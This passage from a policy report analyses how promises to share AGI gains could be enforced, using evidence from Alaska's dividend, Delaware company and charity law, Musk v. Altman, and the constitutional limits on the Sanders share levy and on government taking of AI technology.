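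4. To see how large a difference could arise by chance, they repeated the exercise 1,836 times, pretending that a dividend had begun in other states or years.

The share of people with jobs was 0.1 percentage points higher in Alaska than in the synthetic version. About 94% of the pretend dividends produced a bigger difference, so the real dividend seems to have had no effect on employment. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, from about 10% of the population. The increase was largest among married women, at 3.5 points. Some people may have cut their hours, while others who would not have worked may have taken part-time jobs, and the data don't distinguish between the two.

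The 0.1-point estimate for employment is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3. About 64% of Alaskans aged 16 and over had jobs before the dividend, so a fall of 3 points would mean that almost one worker in twenty had stopped working. Given these results, a large drop in employment is unlikely, but a moderate one is possible.

Jones and Marinescu think that two effects canceled out. Studies of lottery winners imply that the extra income alone would reduce employment by about 1.7 percentage points. But Alaskans also spend their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which hire more people as a result. Research on other boosts to spending implies that this would raise employment by about 1.0 percentage point. Employment in local services held up better than in industries that sell outside the state, which fits this explanation, although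 the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

A national AI dividend might not provide the same boost as Alaska's. The Permanent Fund earns most of its money outside Alaska, so its dividend brings new spending into the state. If a national fund raised cash by selling shares to American investors, much of the money would only move from some Americans to others. Poorer recipients would probably spend more of it than the investors would have, so there could still be some gain, but Alaska's results may overstate the effect of a national dividend.

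Alaska's results are a reasonable guide to the effects of the $1,000 a year that Sanders proposes, since an average Alaskan family received about $3,900 in total, but a poor one for payments large enough to live on, which people would need if AGI replaced most jobs. With payments that large, more people might choose not to work, but fewer jobs would be available anyway.

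## Enforcing a promise through company and charity law

Once a company has AGI, its shareholders could be hundreds of billions of dollars richer if it broke an earlier promise to share the gains or obey a charity. Enforcing the promise would then depend on someone having the right to sue and being willing to use it.

### Six ways to bind a company

The table covers the main legal tools for a company incorporated in Delaware, as OpenAI and Anthropic both are.

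| Tool | Who can sue | What a court can order | How the company could escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clause in the company's charter | Shareholders | Stop or cancel an act that breaks the clause | Amend the charter, or merge into a company without the clause |
| Special class of shares | Whoever holds them | Stop the act, or seat the directors the holder chose | Win over the holder, or move the business elsewhere |
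| Contract with a foundation | The foundation, and outsiders the contract names | Damages, or sometimes performance | Renegotiate with friendly foundation directors, or break the contract and pay |
| Public benefit corporation's purpose | Shareholders above a threshold | Stop or redo a decision | Show that directors weighed the purpose, or vote to drop it |
| Charitable trust | The attorney general, trustees and sometimes donors | Return assets, remove directors or reverse a deal | Deny that a trust exists, or rely on the time limit for suing |
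| Signed agreement with an attorney general | That attorney general | Perform the agreement | Persuade a later attorney general to relax it |

A few words can determine whether a charter clause protects shareholders in a merger. In 1989 a Delaware court let Warner Communications merge without a separate vote of one class of its shareholders, because the clause protecting them did not clearly cover mergers. In 1998 Delaware's supreme court ruled for the shareholders of Avatex, whose charter clause covered harmful changes "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The terms of OpenAI's Class N stock have similar wording, according to the California Attorney General's agreement with the company.

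Special shares are easier to enforce than most promises, because the holder does not have to prove that anyone suffered a loss. If OpenAI seated a director whom the Foundation had not appointed, the Foundation could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to decide who the rightful directors were.

A contract is weaker when the same people run both sides of it. The safety committee's power to approve or block OpenAI's decisions comes partly from a contract between the Foundation and the company. If the company broke that contract, the Foundation would have to sue, but most of the Foundation's directors are also directors of the company.

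### Why a benefit corporation's purpose is hard to enforce

In Delaware, only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to weigh its public purpose. They must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it trades on a stock exchange, at least $2 million of stock if that is less. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, 2% is worth about $17 billion. A worker who lost a job to the company's AI, or a town near its data center, could not sue on this ground.

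Even when shareholders qualify to sue, the legal test favors directors. Directors meet their duty if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that some sensible person could approve. Suppose a company's directors read a safety team's objections to a new model, discuss them for an hour, and release the model anyway because a competitor is about to launch. A suit would probably fail because the directors weighed the purpose against profit.

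Shareholders also have little reason to sue for more public benefit when it would cost them money. The balancing duty covers their financial interests too, so they could equally complain that directors gave the purpose too much weight.

Since 2020, a Delaware public benefit corporation has needed only a majority of the votes to drop its public purpose and become an ordinary company, unless its charter requires more. OpenAI would also need the Foundation's approval to change its mission, so the Foundation's special shares protect the purpose better than benefit corporation law does.

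### Charity law and the officials who enforce it

Charity law is stronger than company law because a charity's assets must serve its charitable purpose. An attorney general doesn't need to own shares to ask a court to recover assets, remove a charity's directors or stop a sale. Two older cases show that officials can achieve a lot with this power but use it unevenly.

#### Blue Cross of California

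In the early 1990s Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary called WellPoint and sold about a fifth of WellPoint to the public. The state regulator at first did not require it to set anything aside for charity. Consumer groups and legislators objected that the value of the business still belonged to the public because a nonprofit had built it. In 1996 Blue Cross completed its conversion, and more than $3 billion went to two new health foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

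OpenAI's 2019 reorganization resembled Blue Cross's first step, since the nonprofit moved its staff and technology into a for-profit subsidiary. But the health foundations received the value of the business and gave up running it, so they could sell their shares and invest elsewhere, while the OpenAI Foundation kept control and ended up with about a quarter of the equity. Blue Cross is therefore a good precedent for demanding full payment when a charity leaves a business, but a weaker one when the charity stays in charge.

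#### Hershey

Milton Hershey left his chocolate company to a trust that runs a school for poor children. By 2002 the trust owned about 31% of the company and controlled about 77% of the votes. That July its trustees announced that they would explore a sale, because so much of the trust's money depended on one business. People in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale, and in early September a judge temporarily blocked it. Two weeks later the trustees turned down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum maker Wrigley.

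Within two months, Fisher stopped one of the largest sales in the food industry, which shows that an attorney general can move quickly. But it is doubtful that he helped the charity. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in 2008 that abandoning the sale cost the trust about $850 million. The trust's beneficiaries were schoolchildren, but Fisher had a political incentive to protect the workers and their neighbors, who could vote.

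#### Will and budget

An official who can sue may decide not to. In a 2016 survey by the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School, the states that replied had a total of fewer than 400 full-time staff overseeing charities, and OpenAI alone could hire more lawyers than that. California's Rob Bonta found the resources to review OpenAI's restructuring in a year-and-a-half investigation, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The Foundation must pay for his outside experts only for major changes that require advance notice, so his office has to fund any other investigation itself, such as one into a missing annual report.

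California's officials also want OpenAI to stay. The agreement opens with several paragraphs about the jobs and tax revenue the company brings to the state. An attorney general who enforced the agreement strictly could drive some of those jobs away.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was the main attempt by a private person to enforce its charitable promises. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out the history in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, available on FindLaw. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million from 2016 to 2020, including $12.7 million for its offices. In September 2017 he told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Sam Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

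Two months later Greg Brockman wrote in his private notes that he did not want to say they were committed, and that if they became a benefit corporation three months after saying so, "then it was a lie". In 2019 OpenAI moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property to the new capped-profit subsidiary. Altman had sent Musk draft terms and a draft announcement, but the judge found no evidence that he told Musk about the details of the cap or the transfer of nearly all the assets.

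#### The claims

Musk sued in August 2024. He originally made 26 claims, OpenAI (2026) noted in a court filing, and four against OpenAI were due for trial in the spring of 2026. By opening statements two remained, according to The Next Web:

- breach of charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had accepted his money for a specific charitable purpose and then abandoned it
- unjust enrichment, meaning that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had kept gains that they had no right to keep

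A third claim was that Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI break its obligations.

Musk wanted up to $134 billion returned to the charity and Altman removed from his positions. He also asked the court to undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business and hold it to its commitments on safety and open research, according to a filing published by Law360. He gave up any personal share of the money. OpenAI complained that he had abandoned the only remedy he had pursued, then switched to others just before trial.

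#### Whether a donor can sue

Musk first asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to let him sue as a relator, a private person authorized to bring a case on behalf of the public. Bonta's office refused in April 2025, two months after Musk bid for the nonprofit's assets. The office wrote that a relator normally has no personal stake, whereas Musk seemed to want the assets for himself, according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). In June the office declined to reconsider.

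Musk therefore had to show that he could sue as a donor, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers decided that he could. California's supreme court held in 1964 that both the attorney general and people with a special interest in a charitable trust can sue to enforce it. In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor who had funded a medical professorship at UCLA sue after the university failed to appoint someone who met the donor's conditions. Newer legal guidance explicitly includes the person who created the trust among those who can sue.

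OpenAI replied that Musk had given most of the money through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds, which are accounts whose donor recommends gifts but no longer owns the money. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that the judge rejected this argument too. During the first week of the trial, the two sides were still disputing his right to sue, this time over whether OpenAI had "solicited" his donations, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026).

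The ruling helps donors, but few people could have used it as Musk did. A member of the public who had given OpenAI nothing would have had no case, and most donors could not pay for years of litigation against a company this rich. Musk could, but he was also a competitor, which is partly why the state would not support him.

#### The verdict on timing

After a three-week trial, a nine-member jury took less than two hours on May 18, 2026, to decide that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, which put the cut-off at August 5, 2021. The American Bazaar gives slightly later cut-offs for the other two claims.

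Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know about it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that it had created the for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Its lawyer also argued that any trust had ended when Musk stopped contributing in September 2020, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The second argument is generally weak, because donors who stop giving do not normally cancel the conditions on their earlier gifts.

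The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The jury never reached the other questions, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains. Nobody has therefore decided:

- whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust
- whether OpenAI broke it, in 2019 or later
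- whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves at the charity's expense
- what a court should do about it now

In March 2025, the judge refused to block the restructuring before trial but strongly indicated that she would be inclined to block it if a trust existed, according to Fortune (2025). The verdict is not evidence that she was wrong.

Musk said the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the outcome a "calendar technicality" (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, 2026). No appeals court appears to have ruled by early December. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when time ran out was a question of fact and she thought substantial evidence supported the jury's answer (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion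 lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). If Musk won the appeal, he would probably get a new trial rather than $134 billion.

The time limit for suing is a serious problem for promises about AGI because a company can move away from a promise in small steps over many years. The first step may do too little harm to justify a lawsuit but still start the limitation period, so a donor who waits for clear proof may wait too long. California law gives the attorney general more time than a donor, ten years, to sue over charitable assets.

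The case also revealed facts OpenAI had not published. An OpenAI witness put the original total profit cap at "north of $250 billion", close to Matt Levine's estimate of $272 billion. The January ruling confirms press reports of 20% yearly increases in the cap, at least for Microsoft's 2023 investment, whose cap started at $60 billion.

### Enforcing the 2025 agreements

If OpenAI broke its agreement with California, the attorney general could take the company to the superior court in San Francisco. The agreement lists no fines, so a judge would probably just order OpenAI to do what it had promised. Such an order would be almost no burden if it only required the company to publish a late report, but it would matter a great deal if it restored the Foundation's right to choose directors.

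The attorney general's agreement is formally with the Foundation alone, although many of the promises concern the company. If the company broke one, he would have to ask the court to make the Foundation use its control of the company. That should work as long as the Foundation has control, but enforcement would be simpler if the company had signed too.

A lawsuit under ordinary charity law is a stronger threat than an order to perform. His decision not to object to the recapitalization depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his rights. If he learned that OpenAI had hidden something important, he could argue that his consent no longer held and bring that suit.

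The 21 days' notice of a major change is short for a company this complicated, since the 2025 review took a year and a half. But a notice counts only if it includes all the material facts, so the attorney general could gain time by showing that one was missing. He would then have to persuade a judge to block the change, as Fisher did in Pennsylvania.

The agreement also has gaps:

- It lets the attorney general and the Foundation end it by written consent, without a hearing or a court's approval.
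- It fixes the Foundation's own mission only as of the recapitalization, and the list of changes that need notice covers the company's mission but not the Foundation's. Charity law would still restrict what the Foundation did with assets it already held.
- It gives nobody outside the state government an explicit right to enforce it.

Delaware's attorney general set out similar commitments, including advance notice of major governance changes, in a Statement of No Objection, according to Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. Delaware can also use its general authority over nonprofits incorporated there and sue in the Court of Chancery, whose judges specialize in company disputes. If one attorney general loses interest, the other can still act, although both negotiated the same deal and might be reluctant to admit that it had failed.

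Bonta's office confirmed in reply to a public records request that it is still investigating OpenAI. The request came from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations described in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026). A coalition like this can press an official to act, as consumer groups did over Blue Cross, but it cannot bring the case itself.

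### What a stock listing would change

If OpenAI listed its shares on a stock exchange, shareholders could sue over its public purpose much more easily. The stake they need to bring a case would fall from about $17 billion to $2 million. Some of the new plaintiffs might be charities or unions that bought stock to sue, but most would probably be investors who thought the company was giving up too much profit.

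Such investors would have an obvious argument, because the company's articles, as Bracy points out, do not define the safety decisions on which directors may consider only the mission. If the board delayed releasing a model and the share price fell by 10%, shareholders could argue that the delay was a commercial decision and that the board should therefore have weighed their losses.

Federal securities law would add another enforcer, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies. OpenAI would have to describe the Foundation's powers accurately to investors, who could sue over misleading statements. EyesOnOpenAI has asked the SEC to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses these risks. Ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine Altman's business dealings, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. But securities law protects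 people who buy shares. If OpenAI admitted in its prospectus that the Foundation would rarely overrule the company, investors could hardly claim they were misled, and the charity's beneficiaries would gain only the information.

A public listing of OpenAI's shares may have its largest effect on remedies. Musk asked the court to undo OpenAI's conversion, which would have been hard even with a limited number of private investors. A judge would be even less willing to do it after millions of people had bought shares in good faith. In the Blue Cross case, WellPoint already had public shareholders when the state secured the charitable payment, which funded new foundations and left the conversion in place.

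### Moving to another state

OpenAI could move its offices, the company's legal home or the Foundation's legal home, and each move would have different effects.

OpenAI promised to keep both headquarters in California, but only as far as its directors' duties and the Foundation's mission allow, so the directors could defend a move as good for the mission. Moving out of the state would require 21 days' notice, and the agreement would remain in force afterward. California also supervises charities from other states if they do business or hold assets there.

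The company could instead reincorporate outside Delaware, as SpaceX did when it moved to Texas in 2024. The Foundation could block a move that particularly harmed its Class N rights. Even a move that kept the same wording might weaken those rights, because courts in the new state could interpret it differently. The rule that directors consider only the mission on safety questions relies on a section of Delaware law that lets a charter change directors' usual powers.

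If the Foundation itself reincorporated elsewhere, Delaware's attorney general could lose much of her authority over it. California's agreement does not list this among the changes that need notice, though other laws might require notice. The Foundation's existing assets would keep their charitable purpose, but the official responsible for protecting them might be less interested in doing so.

### Clauses for a well-drafted arrangement

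A new agreement could close many of these gaps. Directors generally have the power to make such a promise while its expected cost is modest, as with a Windfall Clause, so a company should sign early.

Whenever a charity exchanges one right for another, an independent valuer should estimate what each is worth. The attorney general or another outsider should choose the valuer, and the company should pay. The valuer should publish a figure for each right that accounts for the chance of an extremely large profit. The contract could also require a second valuation five years later. If the company had done far better than the first valuation assumed, it would have to issue the charity more shares.

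The charity and the company should have separate boards. A few directors can sit on both to share information, but most of the charity's directors should have no seat on the company's board and no financial interest in the company or its suppliers. On an 11-member board, six such directors could vote to sue the company without the other five. The charity also needs its own lawyers and enough cash to pay them during a long dispute.

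The agreement should name several outside enforcers, such as a university, a consumer group and a charity in another country, and give each the right to sue to enforce it. The company should have to send them the documents they need and pay their reasonable legal costs. To avoid a repeat of the dispute over Musk's motives, the agreement could bar competitors from being enforcers and require any money recovered to go to the charity. It should also start the time limit for suing on the day an enforcer learns of a breach, and treat every new breach separately.

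The duty to share should not depend on anyone declaring that AGI exists. The contract could take effect on the earliest of several events, such as yearly revenue passing $300 billion, someone buying control of the company, or the arrival of January 1, 2032. The fixed date would cover a company that used AGI only internally and so might report little revenue. An independent trustee could hold the promised shares from the day of signing and release them to the charity when an auditor confirmed one of these events. If the company disagreed, it would have to sue to get the shares back.

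## Constitutional limits on taking shares or technology

Congress could take shares or technology from a company that has not agreed to it by contract, but the Constitution limits how. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, but not when it collects a tax. Some taxes, however, are invalid unless Congress divides them among the states by population. The Sanders bill, which would make AI companies issue half of their shares to a public fund, could be unconstitutional either as a taking without just compensation or as a tax that is not divided this way.

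### Excise or direct tax

An excise is a tax on an activity, such as selling whiskey or running a business, while a direct tax is a tax on people or property. The Constitution requires Congress to apportion direct taxes among the states by population, but the Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes from this requirement, as Mayer Brown's *US Supreme Court Decision Alert* (2024) explains.

Apportionment by population would make the Sanders levy unworkable. West Virginia has about 0.5% of the US population, so its taxpayers would owe 0.5% of the total. If the levy raised the $7 trillion that Sanders hopes for, they would owe $35 billion, even though no leading AI developer has its headquarters in the state.

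Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who proposed the levy, argue that it can count as an excise because a company would owe it only if it did enough AI business. Some old precedents support them. In 1911, two years before the Sixteenth Amendment, the Supreme Court upheld a 1% tax on corporate profits as an excise on doing business as a corporation. After the First World War, corporations paid a yearly excise of $1 for every $1,000 of the value of their stock, and the Court accepted that too.

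Opponents can reply that $1 per $1,000 is 0.1%, not 50%, and that the Sanders levy depends much more on what a company is worth than on what it does. Suppose two companies each take in $300 million a year from AI, but investors value one at $2 billion and the other at $200 billion. The first would owe shares worth $1 billion, and the second would owe shares worth $100 billion. Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that their tax would probably look like a property tax in its economic effect. The bill's additional tax on later share sales is easier to defend, because issuing shares is a transaction.

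*Moore v. United States* (2024) offers support to both sides. The Court voted 7–2 to uphold a one-time tax, enacted in 2017, on Americans who owned shares in certain foreign companies, based on profits the companies had earned but not paid out. The majority described taxes on activities and transactions as indirect, which helps the bill's sponsors. But the Moores' company had earned income, while the Sanders levy would apply even to a company that had never made a profit, so the exemption for income taxes would not cover it. The majority also left open whether wealth taxes are constitutional, according to BDO's *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Section 965 Transition Tax*. Four of the nine justices wrote that Congress cannot tax unrealized gains without apportioning the tax, and they would probably object to a tax on a company's paper value.

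Steptoe's *Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Transition Tax* argues that wealth taxes face a further obstacle because the Court remarked that due process would prevent Congress from arbitrarily taxing both a company and its shareholders. This obstacle matters less here because the bill taxes only the company.

### Tax or taking

Even if the levy qualified as an excise, a court could still find that it took private property. The law professor Ilya Somin argues this in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), written shortly before Sanders published the bill's text. If Congress could avoid paying compensation by calling a seizure a tax, he argues, it could take over someone's house and call that a tax payable in land-use rights. Taking only half, as Sanders proposes, doesn't avoid the problem, because the Supreme Court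 once found a taking when a building's owner had to give up a small part of the roof for a cable television box. Somin adds that control is a key element of ownership, and that Sanders openly wants control.

The closest precedent is a 2015 Supreme Court case about raisins. Under a price-support program from the Great Depression, the government could make growers hand over up to half of their crop for little or no payment, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture II* (2015). When the Horne family refused, the government fined them the market value of the raisins and added civil penalties (Supreme Court, 2015). Eight of the nine justices agreed that the program took private property.

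The justices also rejected the argument that the growers had accepted the program by choosing to sell raisins. The government cannot require people to give up property without compensation as a condition of selling their goods across state lines, according to SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*. The Sanders bill has a similar condition, since a company could earn more than $200 million a year from AI only by giving up half of its shares.

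#### Oysters and raisins

The sponsors' best answer is that *Horne* was not about a tax. The New York Times reported that Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished wholesale appropriation from taxation and regulation. Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely instead on a 1929 case, in which the Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, to argue that a tax can also be collected in shares. Maryland required packers to turn over a tenth of their empty shells, or the equivalent in money, and used the shells to restore its oyster beds.

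But in *Horne* the justices distinguished the oyster case because wild oysters belonged to Maryland, so the packers were paying for something they had obtained from the public, whereas the raisins belonged to the growers. If a judge accepted Sanders's claim that AI is "a public resource", which the U.S. Senate bill lists among its findings, OpenAI would be in a similar position to the packers. A judge probably would not accept it, because Maryland had legal title to its oysters, and no law gives the United States title to humanity's writing.

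#### How shares differ from raisins

Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that issuing new shares dilutes the old ones without confiscating them. The raisin growers lost some of their raisins, while an AI company's shareholders would keep every share they had. This distinction is real but not very convincing, because if the number of shares doubled, someone who owned a tenth of the company would own a twentieth, the same stake as if the government had seized half of that person's shares.

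Bearer-Friend and Polcz have a better argument when they compare listed shares to cash. Courts tend to treat a demand for money as a tax and a demand for a specific, irreplaceable asset as a taking. They call this the most substantial hurdle for their tax, and say that no court has decided whether a demand for publicly traded shares is a tax or a taking. Anthropic's ordinary shares now trade every day, so the comparison with cash suits them. It works less well for OpenAI's shares, which are not listed, and hardly at all for the special shares that control both companies, because those have no market price.

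Courts also consider whom a measure affects and what it pays for. The Sanders levy resembles a tax because it applies to every company above a threshold and pays for public benefits, but it also resembles a taking because it requires companies to hand over a particular asset that carries votes. A high rate would not by itself make it a taking. In 1934 the Court upheld a tax on margarine heavy enough to threaten the business, although it left room to strike down a tax so arbitrary that it amounted to confiscation.

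As written, the levy would probably lose in court. The government would receive the shares themselves, with the power to elect directors, and judging by *Horne*, most justices would call that an appropriation. Congress could improve the levy's chances by stating the tax in dollars and letting companies pay in cash or non-voting shares. But that could worsen the levy's other constitutional problem, because a dollar tax of half a company's value looks even more like a direct tax on property.

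Calling the measure a tax could still help the government at first. A federal law generally bars suits to stop the collection of a tax, so a company may have to pay and then sue for a refund. Companies would argue for an exception, because the fund could vote the shares and replace directors during the case, and a refund would not undo those decisions.

### What compensation would cost

Just compensation normally means the market value of the property when the government takes it, according to *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). If a company worth $1 trillion has 100 shares and issues 100 more to the government for nothing, each share falls from $10 billion to $5 billion and the existing owners lose $500 billion.

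The government could pay the owners that $500 billion directly, or it could buy the 100 new shares from the company at the old price of $10 billion each. Buying the shares would cost $1 trillion, but the company would keep the money and be worth $2 trillion.

| | Pays nothing | Pays the owners for their loss | Buys new shares at the market price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government's cost | Nothing | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
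| Value of government's half | $500 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
| Existing owners' shares and cash | $500 billion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Government's gain | $500 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

If the government compensated shareholders, no wealth would be transferred from them to the public. Borrowing the $500 billion at 4% would cost the government $20 billion a year in interest. A fund that paid out 5% of its value would distribute $25 billion a year, or about $71 per American, but only about $14 of that would be left after interest. Buying the whole $7 trillion fund would cost roughly as much as the federal government spends in a year.

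The public would still get voting rights, and it would profit if the shares later rose in value by more than the interest on the debt. A government that mainly wanted influence over AGI might consider the shares worth the price, but it would be risking borrowed money on AI companies.

The government could try to reduce the compensation it owes by relying on *Bauman v. Ross* (1897), which allowed it to subtract any benefit that a taking brings to the property the owner keeps. It might argue that having a public shareholder would make an AI company safer from hostile laws and therefore more valuable. That would be hard to prove, especially if the share price fell when the legislation passed. Courts also generally ignore a fall in price caused by the government's own plan to take the property, so Congress could not pay less by first driving down the share price.

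The special shares would be harder to price. A court would have to decide, for example, what half of the votes on the Anthropic founders' share were worth.

Regulation would be cheaper than taking shares or technology. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah 2026) suggests that the United States may need to treat AI companies as public utilities. Governments have long controlled utilities' prices and services without buying the companies. A utility's owners can claim compensation only if the regulation goes too far, for instance by setting prices too low to allow a fair return. The paper also recommends a golden share, like the one in U.S. Steel. A company could grant one voluntarily, but forcing it to issue one would raise the same takings question as the Sanders bill.

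### Whether the president could dismiss the fund's commissioners

The Sanders bill would let the president dismiss the fund's commissioners only for cause, such as neglect of duty. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) members had the same protection when Sanders introduced his bill. Eleven days later, on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down that protection by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed two FTC commissioners because their service did not fit his administration's priorities, and the Court held that he could.

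The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it for him. The Federal Trade Commission writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court. The justices did not fully define executive power, and they accepted that some bodies Congress creates have none.

Supporters of the AI fund could argue that its commissioners would do none of those things. They would vote shares and choose directors, as a pension fund does. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say the commission is modeled on the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal by five votes to four.

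The AI commission would differ from the Federal Reserve in ways that would probably let the president remove its members at will. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority relied on the history of the first two national banks. The federal government owned part of the First Bank, much as the fund would own part of OpenAI, but only private stockholders could hold the bank's directors to account, and the bank's job was to maintain a sound currency. The AI commission would sit inside the Treasury Department and use public property to promote goals set by Congress, such as worker welfare and public safety. That looks much more like carrying out a law against private companies, which the Court regards as executive power.

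The fund would probably survive such a ruling, because in similar cases the Court has removed only the invalid protection and left the rest of the law in place. The president could then dismiss commissioners who voted against his wishes, and so control up to half of the votes at every large AI company. He would also control the Federal Trade Commission, which would enforce the bill's rules for splitting up companies. The bill's requirement that he choose commissioners from lists written by congressional leaders could also face a constitutional challenge.

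Congress has some ways to limit this power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members or a supermajority before a commission can act. If the AI fund needed five of seven votes, at least one would have to come from outside the largest party's four members. A president who dismissed the members outside that party could stop the fund from acting but could not direct it alone. The Senate could also refuse to confirm replacements. But a fund that could not act would be unable to use its votes to stop a dangerous model.

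### Whether the company would become part of the government

A private company can ban users for their political opinions, but the government generally cannot. If OpenAI became a government body because the government owned half of it, its users could claim free-speech rights against ChatGPT's rules, and its employees might be entitled to a hearing before dismissal.

The leading case is about Amtrak, the national passenger railroad. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment binds a corporation if the government created it by a special law to pursue public goals and keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The government did not create OpenAI, and half of the votes would not guarantee a majority of the board. OpenAI would therefore probably remain legally private, even though the government would usually win shareholder votes.

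The Constitution would bind the commission from the start. If the commission used its votes to make a chatbot stop criticizing the president, users could argue that the government was censoring them through the company. Courts can treat a private company's decision as the government's when officials coerced or strongly encouraged it, and evidence that the commission gave the company instructions would help the users' case.

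Part ownership would not normally make the government pay for harm caused by the company's AI. Avi-Yonah notes that shareholders are generally not liable for a company's debts or wrongs, and that the government is usually immune from lawsuits. He thinks the greater danger is political, because voters may blame the government for not preventing the harm.

### Taking technology

The government has more power over patents than over shares. A law dating from 1910 lets the government and contractors working for it use any patented invention without permission. The patent's owner can sue for reasonable compensation but cannot get a court order to stop the use. If OpenAI patented a training method, the Defense Department could pay Google to use it on a military model, and OpenAI's only remedy would be money from the government.

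This power would not give AGI to the public. It covers only use by or for the government, so Google could not rely on it to use the method in products for ordinary customers. It also does not cover the model weights, which developers keep secret.

#### Trade secrets

The Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell pesticides. Congress later let the agency use such data when it considered competitors' products, and publish some of it. The result depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data:

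- From 1972 to 1978 the law promised confidentiality, so using or publishing data from those years could be a taking.
- Before and after that period the law made no such promise, and Monsanto had no right to expect secrecy.

Congress therefore has more freedom if it sets the rules before a company hands over its secrets. A law might require developers to deposit a copy of every future model with a government laboratory in return for permission to sell the model. The government would find it harder to obtain existing weights without paying for them.

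The raisin case limits this approach. The justices distinguished *Monsanto* because permission to sell a dangerous pesticide is a valuable benefit from the government, while selling raisins is not. A court would have to decide whether AI is more like the pesticide or the raisins. Evidence that advanced models can help with cyberattacks and weapons favors the pesticide comparison, but danger does not settle the question. Tobacco is dangerous too, yet in 2002 a federal appeals court ruled that Massachusetts could not make tobacco companies disclose their secret ingredient lists for possible publication without compensation.

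The compensation owed would depend on what the government did with the model's weights. If it ran a copy on secure computers for its own work, the company would lose roughly what the government would have paid for a license. If it published the weights, the company could lose nearly all of the model's value, and taxpayers would have to cover that loss.

#### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defense contracts and fill them before other orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, which could include time in a data center. In 2023, the Biden administration used the act's information-gathering powers to make developers report on large training runs and safety tests. Congress must periodically renew most of the act.

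A president could plausibly use the Defense Production Act to make a company fill military orders first for a model it already sells. Using the act to demand the model's weights is much more doubtful. The government's best argument is that the word "allocate" in the act is broad enough to cover such a demand. The company could best respond that the act's regulations let it reject an order for something it does not supply, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their leading models, not copies. The original act also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953.

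The act does not let the president take shares, and an emergency alone would not allow him to seize an AI company. When Harry Truman took over most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress.

### What law a voluntary gift would need

A gift such as the 5% stake OpenAI has discussed would avoid the question of whether the government is taking property, but officials would still need legal authority to accept and use it. An existing law lets the Treasury accept shares and similar property from anyone who wants to help reduce the national debt, but the Treasury has to sell them and use the money for that purpose. A gift of OpenAI shares worth $42.6 billion would pay off about 0.1% of the debt, and the public would own none of the company afterward.

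President Trump's 2025 order to plan a sovereign wealth fund could not create one, as DeHaven pointed out in an analysis quoted by Thomson Reuters. A lasting public fund would need an act of Congress that:

- lets a named agency accept the shares and keep them
- decides who votes them, or makes them non-voting
- lets the fund keep its income and buy other investments, since money that agencies receive normally goes to the Treasury
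- authorizes payments to citizens, because the Constitution forbids spending from the Treasury without an appropriation

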